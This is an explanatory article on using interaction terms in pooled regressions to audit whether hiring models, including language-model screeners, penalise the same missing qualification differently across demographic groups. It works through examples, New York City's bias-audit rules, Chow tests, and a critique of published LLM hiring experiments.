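# Testing whether a model penalises the same mismatch differently across groups: interaction terms in pooled regressions

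## Does the same mismatch cost every group the same?

Many employers use software to score job applications. Such software can treat groups of people differently, so researchers, regulators and sometimes the employers themselves audit it. They feed it applications, or collect its past decisions, and compare the results across groups, such as men and women or applicants of different races. A common kind of audit compares the groups' averages. A narrower one tests whether the software takes the same number of points off a man and a woman who both lack a skill that the job requires.

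The *score* is the number or decision the software (the "model") gives a candidate. A *mismatch* is a shortfall against the job's requirements, such as a missing programming language or two years of experience instead of the required five. The *penalty* is the change in score the mismatch causes when everything else about the candidate stays the same. A *group* is any set of people the auditor wants to compare with another, and the *reference group* is the one used as the baseline.

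### A worked example

Suppose a model scores candidates from 0 to 10. There are two groups, A and B, of equal size, and half the candidates in each lack a required skill. The average scores look like this:

| | Has the skill | Lacks the skill | Penalty | Average of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Group B | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| B minus A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

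Both groups average 7.0, so an auditor who compares averages finds no difference between them. But lacking the skill lowers a candidate's score 1.5 times as much in group B as in group A. The averages match because group B's members with the skill score a little higher than group A's, while those without it score a little lower.

The usual tool for picking this up is a regression, a formula that predicts the score from a candidate's features. Each feature gets a *coefficient*, the number of points by which the predicted score changes when that feature rises by one and the other terms in the formula stay put. Group and skill are not quantities, so the auditor turns each into a *0/1 variable*. Here B equals 1 for candidates in group B and 0 for those in group A, the reference group. M equals 1 for candidates with the mismatch and 0 for the rest. The auditor then adds one more variable, the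 product B × M, which equals 1 only for group B candidates who lack the skill. This product is the *interaction term*. For the table above the formula comes out as:

score = 8.0 + 0.5 B − 2.0 M − 1.0 (B × M) + residual

The 8.0 is the average score of group A candidates who have the skill. The coefficient on B is the *baseline gap*, written θ. Among candidates with the skill, group B scores half a point higher. The coefficient on M is group A's penalty for the mismatch, two points. The last coefficient, the *interaction coefficient* λ, is the extra effect of the mismatch in group B. It is −1.0, so group B loses one point more than group A. The *residual* is a candidate's actual score minus the score the formula gives. A group B candidate who lacks the skill and scores 5.9, where the formula gives 5.5, has a residual of +0.4.

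Separate regressions for the two groups would give the same penalties of two and three points. The pooled regression estimates the difference between them as a single number that the auditor can test.

θ is the gap between the groups at one setting of the other features, in this case for people who have the skill. It is easy to misread as the overall gap. If the auditor had coded M the other way round, with 1 for having the skill, θ would have been −0.5 and λ +1.0, but the scores would have been the same.

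The overall gap, or *average gap*, follows from the two coefficients. If a share p of each group has the mismatch, then:

average gap = θ + λ × p

With p at one half, the average gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Group B comes out 0.3 points ahead if a fifth of each group lacks the skill, and 0.3 points behind if four fifths do. The model is the same in each case, and only the mix of applicants differs. An average gap of zero can therefore be due to who happened to apply, and it may not hold the next year.

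Real groups seldom have the mismatch equally often, and this difference also affects the gap between their average scores. Say 40% of group A and 60% of group B lack the skill. Group A now averages 7.2 and group B 6.7, a gap of −0.5. Most of the gap (−0.4) arises because the share of candidates who take a penalty of at least two points is 20 percentage points higher in group B. The remaining −0.1 comes from θ and λ, that is, from the model scoring similar candidates differently depending on their group.

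### How sure can the auditor be?

The table gives exact averages, but an auditor has only a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different λ. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. Suppose it is 0.3 for the λ of −1.0. A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from roughly −1.6 to −0.4. If the auditor repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The *p-value* is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true λ were zero. Here it is about 0.001, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the standard error were 0.6, the same λ would have an interval from about −2.2 to +0.2 and a p-value near 0.10. The auditor could not then rule out equal penalties,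 but could not conclude that the penalties were equal either.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use these tools to estimate a simpler quantity, the average gap between two groups of names. They asked fourteen large language models whether to advance fictitious candidates to a phone screen. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a name more common among Black Americans and the other a name more common among White Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. The much newer GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.14 points, with an interval that included zero. Because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers repeatable, the uncertainty comes mostly from which job postings were sampled. The study averages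 over a whole set of profiles, so a gap near zero leaves open whether a weak spot in the résumé lowered one group's chances more than the other's.

### What an audit of selection rates measures

New York City law requires the comparison of averages. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains the calculation. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor computes each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members who move forward. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor computes each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its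 *impact ratio*. In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) are selected, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

If we apply this procedure to the four-cell example and assume every candidate scores exactly their cell's average, the median of the whole sample lies midway between 6.0 and 8.0. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.00, even though the mismatch penalty is two points in one group and three in the other.

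*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York also requires auditors to compute the ratios for "intersectional" categories, which cross sex with race and ethnicity. In the rule's second illustration, the scoring rate is 25% for Asian women and 75% for Hispanic or Latino men. But the section does not require auditors to group people by the qualifications they lack, which is necessary for comparing penalties. The requirements are a minimum, so auditors can add this comparison.

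US federal agencies have long used a similar calculation. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

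Selection rates are still worth measuring. They show what share of each group gets through, whatever the reason, while a comparison of penalties can miss a group that fares badly only because more of its members lack the skill. But equal selection rates don't prove that the model applies equal standards.

An audit of a real hiring system illustrates how overall figures can hide gaps between men and women in particular types of job. At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies there between 2017 and 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, 7.43% of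 women reached the shortlist against 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 1.010 for jobs paying less than €15,000, 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.032 for part-time jobs.

These figures don't quite show opposite gaps cancelling out, because the even ones are about hiring and the uneven ones are about shortlisting, an earlier stage. A salary band is also a feature of the job rather than a shortfall in the candidate. And the agency's data held nothing on skills, qualifications or work experience, so nobody could use them to calculate how much a missing skill reduced a woman's or a man's chances. To calculate that, an auditor needs data that include the mismatch itself, as in the experiment reported in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026). The experiment found almost no average gap between male and female freelancers, but different penalties for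 some of the same shortfalls.

### Group gaps and unequal accuracy

Unequal penalties are easy to confuse with a plain group gap. Suppose the model took half a point off everyone in group B, so that they scored 7.5 with the skill and 5.5 without it. The penalty would be two points in both groups, so λ would be zero. The average gap would be −0.5 whatever share of people lacked the skill, as long as that share was the same in both groups. This gap may well be discrimination, and an audit of averages would catch it, but an auditor who looked only at λ would miss it.

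Unequal accuracy is a separate matter, and detecting it requires some outside measure of the truth, such as how well people later do the job. A model is less accurate for group B if its scores for that group lie further from the truth. If candidates in the original example deserve 8.25 with the skill and 5.75 without it, in both groups, the model is wrong by exactly a quarter of a point for every candidate. It is equally accurate for A and B, but its penalty is too small for one group and too large for the other. A model may also take two points off everyone who lacks the skill and yet make larger errors for group B, perhaps because it was trained on fewer careers like theirs.

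### Why it matters, and what it does not prove

Even if the averages agree, the members of group B who lack the skill are harmed. They score half a point less than their counterparts in group A. Other members of group B score half a point more, but that does not help those who lack the skill.

The difference also matters in practice because employers rarely use average scores and instead set a cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, half of each group passes and the impact ratio is 1.00. If applicants become scarce and the employer lowers the cutoff to 5.8, everyone in group A passes but only those with the skill pass in group B, and the ratio falls to 0.50. If the employer raises the cutoff to 8.2, only the skilled members of group B pass. The same model can therefore produce parity, a large disadvantage for B or the total exclusion of A, depending on a cutoff that the employer can change quickly.

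Still, a λ that differs from zero does not by itself show that anyone has been treated wrongly, because a 0/1 variable records whether a candidate falls short but not by how much. Suppose a model deducts one point for each missing year of experience in both groups. If the under-experienced candidates are two years short on average in group A and three in group B, the regression will show penalties of two and three points, even though the model has treated every missing year alike. Coding the size of the shortfall would reveal this, if the records include it. Galdón-Clavell likewise presents the Barcelona disparities as differences in outcomes whose causes the data cannot separate.

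An experiment can rule out that explanation by giving both groups identical résumés with only the names changed. A clear difference in penalties then has to come from how the model responds to the name. The size of λ still depends partly on the scale of the scores, since a candidate near the bottom of a 0 to 10 scale has few points left to lose. Regression on scores also cannot show whether the shortfall predicts worse work in one group than in the other, or whether an employer may act on that if it does.

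American law similarly allows employers to justify disparities, even in selection rates. According to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* in the National Law Review (2026), once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because this framework is part of the statute, it would survive the withdrawal of the guidelines.

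## Why one pooled regression gives the same slopes as separate regressions

To compare the penalties in two groups, an auditor can fit a separate regression to each group's scores and subtract one mismatch coefficient from the other, or fit one pooled regression to both groups with an interaction term. Both methods give exactly the same penalties if the pooled regression lets every coefficient differ by group. Their standard errors can differ, however, so the difference in penalties may look significant by one method and not by the other.

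Finding a significant penalty in one group's regression but not in the other's does not show that the penalties differ. Suppose a missing skill lowers the score by 0.5 points in group A and 0.3 points in group B, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only A's penalty is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.28, which could easily be chance. Nettle, in *When should you fit interactions?*, warns that people very often infer a group difference from this kind of comparison, and that such a claim needs a test of the interaction.

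### The model and the proof

With one mismatch, the pooled regression is:

score = α + θ·Group + δ·m + λ·(m·Group) + error

This is the formula from the worked example with letters in place of its numbers. The *intercept* α was 8.0, θ was 0.5, δ was −2.0 and λ was −1.0. Group is 1 for candidates in group B, m is 1 for those with the mismatch, and the error replaces the residual.

Real audits have many features. Hoffmann and colleagues separate the candidate's own characteristics, such as education, from features that compare the candidate with the job, such as a missing skill. If x stands for the characteristics and m for the comparisons, their model is:

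score = α + θ·Group + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ δₙmₙ + Σ φₖ(xₖ·Group) + Σ λₙ(mₙ·Group) + error

Every feature appears twice, once alone and once multiplied by Group. This makes it a *fully interacted model*.

*Least squares*, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. To see what it does here, take the one-mismatch model and set Group to 0 and then to 1. The predicted scores are:

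Group A: α + δ·m

Group B: (α + θ) + (δ + λ)·m

Write c for α + θ and d for δ + λ. The sum that least squares minimises is then:

Σ over A of (score − α − δ·m)² + Σ over B of (score − c − d·m)²

The part for group A contains only α and δ, and the part for group B contains only c and d. Because θ and λ can take any value, α and δ don't restrict c and d. The total is therefore smallest when each part is minimised separately, which is the same as running a separate regression on each group. So δ is the slope from A's regression, d is the slope from B's, and λ = d − δ is the difference between them.

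Adding more features makes the two parts longer but does not mix them. Greene (2017) proves the general case with matrices in *Functional Form, Difference in Differences, and Structural Change*, a chapter of the textbook *Econometric Analysis*. Greene puts the two groups' data in separate blocks with zeros everywhere else, so the least squares formula applies to each block separately.

Each group needs enough data for its own regression, even when the groups are pooled. If everyone in group B has the required skill, neither a separate regression nor the pooled one can estimate that group's penalty for lacking it.

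### Eight scores by hand

The averages in the earlier example could come from these eight candidates:

| | Has the skill | Lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7.8, 8.2 | 5.8, 6.2 |
| Group B | 8.1, 8.9 | 5.1, 5.9 |

In group A the averages are 8.0 and 6.0, so the slope is −2.0. In group B they are 8.5 and 5.5, so the slope is −3.0. The difference, B minus A, is −1.0. The pooled regression has four coefficients for four cells, so it fits each cell's average exactly and also gives λ = −1.0.

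The standard error of λ depends on how far the scores fall from their cell averages. In the pooled regression, each of A's scores is 0.2 away and each of B's is 0.4 away, so the squared residuals add up to 4 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.80. Dividing by the *degrees of freedom*, the eight scores minus the four coefficients, gives an estimated residual variance of 0.20. (The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) An average of two scores has half that variance, 0.10. Since λ combines four such averages, its variance is 0.40 and its standard error is √0.40, or 0.63.

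The groups can also be fitted separately. Group A's squared residuals add up to 0.16, which divided by two degrees of freedom gives a residual variance of 0.08. The slope is the difference between two averages of two scores each, so its variance is also 0.08. The same steps give a slope variance of 0.32 for group B. The two slopes come from different people, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, 0.40, and the standard error is again 0.63.

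With so few candidates, a λ of −1.0 is weak evidence. It is 1.58 standard errors from zero, and with four degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.19.

### When the standard errors part

The two standard errors agree here only because the groups are the same size. The pooled regression assumes that residuals vary equally in both groups, so it averages the two variances, 0.08 and 0.32. This distorts the standard errors of the individual penalties, which are 0.45 for both groups in the pooled regression but 0.28 for A and 0.57 for B in the separate regressions. The two distortions cancel in the standard error of the difference between the slopes.

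They stop cancelling when one group is larger. Suppose an auditor has 400 candidates from group A and 40 from group B, half of each with the mismatch, and λ is still −1.0. The standard error of λ then depends on which group's scores are more spread out:

| Residual standard deviation | One pooled variance | A variance for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in group A, 2 in group B | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 2 in group A, 1 in group B | 0.64 | 0.37 |

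In the top row, the small group has the higher residual variance. The pooled variance comes mostly from the large group, so it understates the uncertainty about B's penalty. The auditor gets a p-value below 0.01 when the correct one is above 0.10. In the bottom row, the pooled variance overstates that uncertainty, and the auditor may miss a difference that the data support.

Two worked examples fit this pattern. Gould, in *Pooling data and performing Chow tests in linear regression*, used invented data with 74 and 71 observations. The residual standard deviations were 15.5 and 6.9, but because the groups were nearly equal in size, allowing each group its own variance only changed the standard error of the slope difference from 0.591 to 0.584. Williams (2015), in *Models for Group Comparisons*, analysed the incomes of 400 White and 100 Black people, and the residuals varied less in the smaller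 group. The pooled regression gives a standard error of 0.081 for the difference in the effect of job experience, while combining the standard errors from the two separate regressions gives 0.071.

The simplest remedy is to make that combination by hand:

standard error of λ = √(standard error of A's slope² + standard error of B's slope²)

Dividing λ by this number gives a test that does not assume equal variances. Gould shows how to get the same result in the pooled regression by weighting each observation by the inverse of its group's residual variance. The weighting does not change the coefficients, and the regression output then includes the corrected standard error for λ.

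*Robust standard errors* are a more general remedy because they use each candidate's own squared residual instead of one common variance. They therefore also allow for scores that vary more among, say, candidates who lack the skill. For the eight scores above, the usual small-sample versions again give 0.63. If many scores come from the same job advert, the auditor must also cluster the errors to account for their similarity.

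Gould points out that the pooled standard errors are more efficient if the variances are equal. But an auditor rarely knows beforehand whether they are, and robust standard errors lose little efficiency in large samples.

### Every control needs its own interaction

The proof worked because no coefficient appeared in both parts of the sum. Suppose the auditor adds a control for education but does not multiply it by Group. The education coefficient now appears in both parts, so least squares fits a single value to both groups, and the other coefficients adjust to it. The slopes may then differ from those in the separate regressions.

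In Williams' data, separate regressions give slopes for job experience of 0.722 for White people and 0.422 for Black people. The interaction coefficient in the fully interacted model equals the difference, −0.300. When Williams lets the effect of experience vary by race but not the effect of education, that coefficient changes to −0.256.

The change can also create a difference where none exists. In an example with 100 candidates in each group, 40 lack both the required skill and a degree, 40 have both, 10 lack only the skill and 10 lack only the degree. The model takes two points off anyone who lacks the skill. For a missing degree, it takes off one point in group A and two in group B. The skill penalty is the same in both groups, so the fully interacted model correctly gives a λ of zero for it.

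Without the interaction between group and degree, the estimated skill penalty is 1.7 points in group A and 2.3 in group B, so λ is −0.6. This happens because 80% of the candidates without the skill also lack a degree, compared with 20% of the candidates with the skill. Group B's extra one-point penalty for a missing degree therefore falls mostly on candidates who also lack the skill, and 0.6 of that point ends up in the estimated gap between the groups' skill penalties.

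A *factorial design*, an experiment that scores every combination of the chosen features, removes this problem. With 25 candidates in each of the four combinations, candidates with and without the skill are equally likely to have a degree. λ for the skill is therefore correctly zero even if the regression omits the degree interaction. But the omission changes the baseline gap θ from zero to −0.5, because θ then includes group B's extra degree penalty averaged over everyone.

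In Hoffmann and colleagues' factorial experiment, the regression comparing candidate groups is fully interacted. The regression comparing types of job, such as remote and on-site work, includes the candidate's own characteristics without interactions, so it is not equivalent to separate regressions by type of job. Because the design is factorial, the missing interactions should not bias the estimates for the mismatches.

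Records of real applicants lack this protection, and they also raise a problem that splitting the data by group cannot solve. Suppose more of group B's candidates are junior, and the model penalises a missing skill more heavily in junior candidates of either group. Group B's average penalty will then be larger because of seniority. To correct for this, the auditor has to include the product of seniority and the mismatch in the regression, because adding only seniority and its interaction with group is not enough.

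deHaan, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Control Variables in Interactive Models*, simulated a problem of this kind with company data. Share prices in their simulation reacted more strongly to surprising earnings at larger firms. Newspaper coverage had no effect at all, but only the larger half of firms received any. A regression without firm size nonetheless found that coverage strengthened the reaction, with an interaction coefficient of 31.95. Adding firm size as an ordinary control left the coefficient at 31.95. Only when they multiplied firm size by the earnings surprise did it fall to 0.11, which was not significant.

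*Interaction Effects Need Interaction Controls* (Simonsohn, 2019) gives the general reason, which is that any rival explanation for an interaction must itself be an interaction. The auditor should therefore multiply a control by group if it is correlated with the mismatch, and by the mismatch if it is correlated with group. When an experimenter assigns names at random, nothing else about the candidate is correlated with group, so the auditor doesn't need the seniority × mismatch term.

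Researchers often leave out the interactions between group and the control variables, and Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi (2025), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, found that restoring them can change published estimates substantially. But Blackwell and Olson (2021), in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions*, warn that including every interaction makes the estimates unstable when there are many controls. They use the lasso, a method that drops weak terms from a regression, to choose which interactions to keep. Dropping interactions means the pooled regression no longer exactly matches separate regressions, because both groups again share some coefficients.

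### One λ, all the slopes, or everything

With a fully interacted model, an auditor can test one λ to see whether a particular mismatch is penalised equally in both groups, or test all the slope differences jointly to see whether any feature counts differently. The *Chow test* checks whether the entire regression is the same for both groups, so it also includes the baseline gap θ.

The Chow test takes its name from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. Chow wanted to know whether a new set of observations follows the same regression as an earlier one, and also covered tests of only some of the coefficients. The usual version fits one regression to everybody, with no group terms, and compares its squared residuals with those of the separate regressions:

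F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / K] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2K)]

S is the sum of squared residuals from the common regression, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate ones. K is the number of coefficients in each regression, including the intercept, and n is the total number of observations. A large F means forcing the groups to share one regression makes the fit much worse.

For the eight scores, the common regression predicts 8.25 with the skill and 5.75 without it. Its squared residuals add up to 1.30, compared with 0.80 for the separate regressions. F is therefore (0.50 / 2) ÷ (0.80 / 4) = 1.25, with a p-value of 0.38.

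According to *Chow Test*, an encyclopedia entry, students in the 1960s found Chow's paper hard to understand. The test spread after 1970, when the economist Franklin Fisher showed that it was an ordinary F test, the standard way to check several coefficients at once. Gujarati (1970) described the approach with 0/1 variables in a note in the *American Statistician*. In this version, the auditor fits the fully interacted model and tests whether θ and the interaction coefficients are all zero. Gould, in *Computing the Chow statistic*, ran Chow's version and the 0/1 version on the same simulated data and got an F of 5.01 each time. The 0/1 version is more useful in an audit because it also shows which coefficients differ.

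Williams' income data give these results:

| What the test compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of job experience only | difference of −0.300, p < 0.001 |
| Effects of experience and education | F = 7.47, p = 0.0006 |
| Both effects and the intercept (Chow test) | F = 14.91, p < 0.0001 |

All three tests are significant here, but they can disagree. If a hiring model takes half a point off everyone in group B but penalises each mismatch equally in both groups, a large enough sample will produce a significant Chow test even though every λ is zero. Reporting that result as evidence of unequal penalties would be a mistake. A joint test may also miss one unequal penalty among twenty equal ones, even though a test of that one λ would have found it.

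The F tests also assume equal residual variances, and the conclusion can depend on that assumption. Greene compares regressions of healthy life expectancy for 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 161 other countries. The Chow test gives an F of 0.64, below the 1.85 needed to reject a common regression. A *Wald test*, which extends the unequal-variance test of one slope to all the coefficients, gives 35.2, above its threshold of 19.7, and so rejects a common regression. The residual standard deviation was about 1.9 years in the OECD and 7.0 elsewhere, so the smaller group again has much less residual variation, which is the case in which a pooled variance hides differences. Greene cautions that the Wald test rejects too often in small samples, and 30 countries are few for a regression with 11 coefficients, so I would not put much trust in either result.

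### More than two groups and the choice of reference

With three groups, the auditor keeps one as the reference, creates a 0/1 variable for each of the others, and multiplies every feature by each of these variables. The same proof applies, except that the sum of squares now splits into three parts.

Suppose the penalties are 2.0 points in group A, 3.0 in B and 2.4 in C, each with a standard error of 0.3. With A as the reference, λ is −1.0 for B and −0.4 for C. The regression output compares B and C with A but not with each other. The penalties in B and C differ by 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. Combining the standard errors of the two λs, which are also 0.42 each, as if they were independent would give 0.60. This is too large because both λs contain the same uncertainty about group A. The auditor can ask the software to test the difference between B and C directly,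 or refit the model with B as the reference.

Changing the reference group does not change the predicted scores or the joint tests. But a small reference group makes every λ imprecise, so a large one is usually better. The auditor should also check who is in the reference group. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues used names suggesting European men, European women and Arabic men. A regression with a 0/1 variable for women but none for Arabic names would compare European women with a mixture of the two groups of men.

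Features have reference levels as well. A candidate's skills might match the job exactly, closely or distantly. Suppose group B loses an extra 0.4 points for a close match and an extra 0.6 for a distant match, both compared with an exact match. If the auditor makes the close match the reference, λ for the distant match changes from −0.6 to −0.2, because it now measures only the step from close to distant.

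The baseline gap is even more sensitive to this choice. In Williams' data, the coefficient for Black people is −2.55 in the model that restricts education and experience to have the same effects for everyone, and +3.41 in the fully interacted model. The sign changes because θ is now the predicted gap between the groups at zero education and zero job experience, and few if any people have neither.

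deHaan and colleagues suggest subtracting each feature's average before multiplying, so that zero stands for an average case. In the hiring example, where half of each group has the mismatch, the auditor would replace m with m − 0.5. The coefficient on Group becomes 0.5 − 1.0 × 0.5 = 0, which is the average gap. λ stays at −1.0, so one regression reports both quantities.

### Getting the sign right

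The meaning of a negative λ depends on what the auditor coded as 1. Hoffmann and colleagues get this wrong in an appendix illustration. They set m to 1 when a candidate *has* the required skill and Group to 1 for women, but then write that a negative λ means women lose more than men when the skill is missing.

Because m is 1 for candidates who have the skill, a negative λ means that having the skill adds fewer points to a woman's score than to a man's, so lacking it lowers her score by less. The opposite reading would be correct if m were 1 for candidates who lack the skill.

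In the worked example, setting h = 1 for candidates who have the skill, instead of m = 1 for those who lack it, changed the interaction coefficient from −1.0 to +1.0, although group B still lost more for lacking the skill. An auditor who followed the appendix would conclude that the model is more lenient towards group B. Because m = 1 − h, the term λ·m·Group equals λ·Group − λ·h·Group, so the interaction coefficient changes sign and the baseline gap goes from θ to θ + λ.

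The appendix's next illustration, which compares large and small firms, contains the same error. The error probably does not affect the main results, because the paper's reference candidate matches the job on every point, so the regressions measure departures from a match. The caption to the chart of group differences also correctly describes a negative coefficient for low experience among women as a heavier penalty for them.

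Swapping the groups also reverses the sign of λ. If group A were coded 1 and B were the reference, the λ of −1.0 would become +1.0. Reversing the skill variable as well would bring it back to −1.0. It is safest to calculate the four predicted scores from the coefficients and subtract to get each group's penalty before describing the result in words.

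## Experiments on language models that vary names and qualifications

An auditor can test how a language model treats a missing skill by comparing its scores for two applications that differ only in that skill. Repeating the comparison with a name associated with another group shows whether the penalty depends on the group. A human recruiter would soon notice thousands of near-identical applications, but a model can score each one separately at little cost. The results of such experiments vary widely. In a hiring audit, the penalties for men with Arabic and European names differed by 3% to 13%. In a mortgage audit, a lower credit score reduced Black applicants' chances of approval about three and a half times as much as White applicants'.

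### A hiring audit with 10,800 invented freelancers

Hoffmann and colleagues work for Malt, which runs a large online marketplace for freelancers in Europe. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model used on the platform, on full-stack developers, who build both the visible part of a website and the software behind it. About 90% of the platform's full-stack developers have male first names.

Each invented profile had a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The projects required five years of experience, and the profiles had one, five or nine. The freelancer's programming skills were an exact, close or distant match for the project. Daily rates ranged from €300 to €500, against a budget of €400. The researchers also varied the freelancer's degree, record on the platform, past employer, and preference for remote or part-time work.

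The researchers paired each of the 10,800 profiles with each of 16 project briefs, making 172,800 pairs. The briefs differed in company size, the recruiter's gender and working arrangements. For each pair, they prompted the model in French to give the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2.5 means 25%, and a short justification. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the scores. The runs disagreed for only 2.5% of the pairs.

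### Why the coefficients show cause and effect

Real freelancers with distant skills might also be more junior or cheaper, but the factorial design gives profiles with distant and matching skills the same mix of seniority and rates. Any difference between their average scores must therefore come from the skills.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes an experiment with five features, each with two values. To measure the effect of one feature, Chupilkin switches it on and off for each of the 16 combinations of the other four and averages the 16 differences. In a balanced design, an ordinary regression without interactions gives exactly this average, even if the features' effects on the language model's ratings don't simply add up.

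The effect of a name on a penalty comes from the same comparison, made once for each kind of name.

These effects are averages over the invented profiles, and a real pool of applicants may have a different mix. Suppose a model takes 1.0 point off junior candidates with distant skills and 0.4 off senior ones. The average penalty would be 0.7 in an experiment with equal numbers of each, but 0.46 on a platform where nine in ten candidates are senior.

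The feature values that Hoffmann and colleagues list would produce 21,600 profiles, twice as many as they scored, and they do not explain the difference. If they left out combinations unevenly, some features may be correlated after all. The comparison between names is still fair as long as each of the three kinds of name appears on the same 3,600 profiles.

### The main penalties

The reference candidate in the regression is a European man with a master's degree and a strong reputation on the platform, who matches the brief on every point. Too little experience lowers the score by 2.25 points, more than any other shortfall. Having no record on the platform lowers it by 1.2 points, skills far from those required by 0.7, and close but inexact skills by 0.3. Wanting remote work when the client requires on-site work lowers it by 0.5, and a daily rate above or below the budget lowers it by between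 0.3 and 0.6.

The names make almost no difference on average. A European woman's name adds 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name adds 0.001, and neither effect is statistically significant.

The regression, a simple sum of penalties, accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, which can pick up interactions without having them specified, reached 0.93, so interactions of all kinds improve the predictions only slightly. Penalties could still differ between groups, because a difference of a few hundredths of a point would barely change R².

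### How the penalties differ by group

Hoffmann and colleagues multiplied every feature by the group to look for such differences. The table shows the interactions they report for Arabic names, with European men as the reference group. Each shortfall is coded 1, so a positive interaction means a lighter penalty.

| Shortfall | Main penalty | Interaction for Arabic names | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
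| Too little experience | −2.25 | +0.071 | 3% lighter |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 | −0.068 | 6% heavier |
| Distant skills | −0.7 | +0.019 | 3% lighter |
| Wants remote work, job is on site | −0.5 | +0.029 | 6% lighter |
| Daily rate €100 below budget | −0.5 | +0.033 | 7% lighter |
| Five projects but no badge | −0.3 | −0.039 | 13% heavier |

The platform awards the badge to some freelancers as a mark of quality. In points, the differences on experience and on having no record are nearly twice as big as the 13% difference, which looks like the largest in the table only because it is a share of a small penalty.

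A man with an Arabic name who matches the brief perfectly also scores 0.026 less than a European man with the same profile. The average gap is nonetheless close to zero because, as in the worked example, the interactions offset this baseline gap. A third of the profiles have too little experience, so the interaction of 0.071 for that mismatch contributes +0.024 to the average gap, which almost cancels the baseline. The other interactions in the table largely offset one another.

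The baseline gap for women is close to zero. The model penalises them more than men for coming from a different industry and for charging too little. It penalises them less for having too little experience or only a bachelor's degree, and for charging too much. Women's and Arabic men's names also receive slightly lower scores when the contract is remote.

The researchers also treated education as a group. Having a bachelor's degree rather than a master's lowers an otherwise perfect candidate's score by nearly 0.10 points. Candidates with a bachelor's degree lose 0.066 points less than those with a master's for too little experience, but 0.014 points more for distant skills. The penalty for having a bachelor's degree is 0.011 points larger for men with Arabic names and 0.014 points smaller for women.

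### Are these differences large enough to matter?

A statistically significant difference may be too small to change a decision. With 172,800 pairs and scores that hardly vary from run to run, an audit can detect differences that no client would notice, even after clustering the standard errors by the 16 briefs.

Because a score of 10 means certain hiring, 0.071 points is 0.7 percentage points of hiring probability, or about a twentieth of the scores' standard deviation of 1.3. Adding the baseline gap to the interaction terms gives the total difference for a particular candidate. A man with an Arabic name and too little experience scores 0.045 points more than a European man in the same position (−0.026 + 0.071). If he has the experience but no record on the platform, he scores 0.094 less. If he lacks both, he scores 0.023 less.

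The worst of these cases lowers the hiring probability by about one percentage point, roughly the same as the model's deduction for wanting part-time work (0.09 points). The missing platform record itself lowers the probability by 12 percentage points whatever the name, so it affects a newcomer far more than the additional penalty for an Arabic name.

A small average difference can come from larger changes for a few people. If a model mostly gives whole or half points, an average difference of 0.07 could mean that 93 profiles in 100 get the same score under both names and seven lose a full point. On a marketplace that shows clients a ranked list, a point could move someone off the first page. Counting how often a change of name changes who makes the shortlist would measure this directly, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report that count.

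### Where the conclusions go beyond the numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that minority candidates receive heavier penalties when they also have weaker signals, such as a lower reputation or a partial skill match. Their results for Arabic names fit the claim about reputation but contradict the claim about skills, since the model was more lenient towards Arabic names when skills were distant. The researchers also don't list skills among the points on which the model was stricter with women. They report heavier skill penalties only for people with a bachelor's degree.

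They also describe the model as applying "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which is stronger than the table supports. Experience, reputation and skills keep the same order of importance under both kinds of name, and the penalties are within 13% of each other. It would be fairer to say that the model applies nearly the same criteria, with small differences that favour men with Arabic names on some points and European men on others.

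The explanations are also guesses. The researchers suggest, for example, that the model penalises women less for high rates because it assumes the recruiter can negotiate a lower rate with them. The experiment shows that the penalty changes with the name, but not why.

### One model, a few signals and one task

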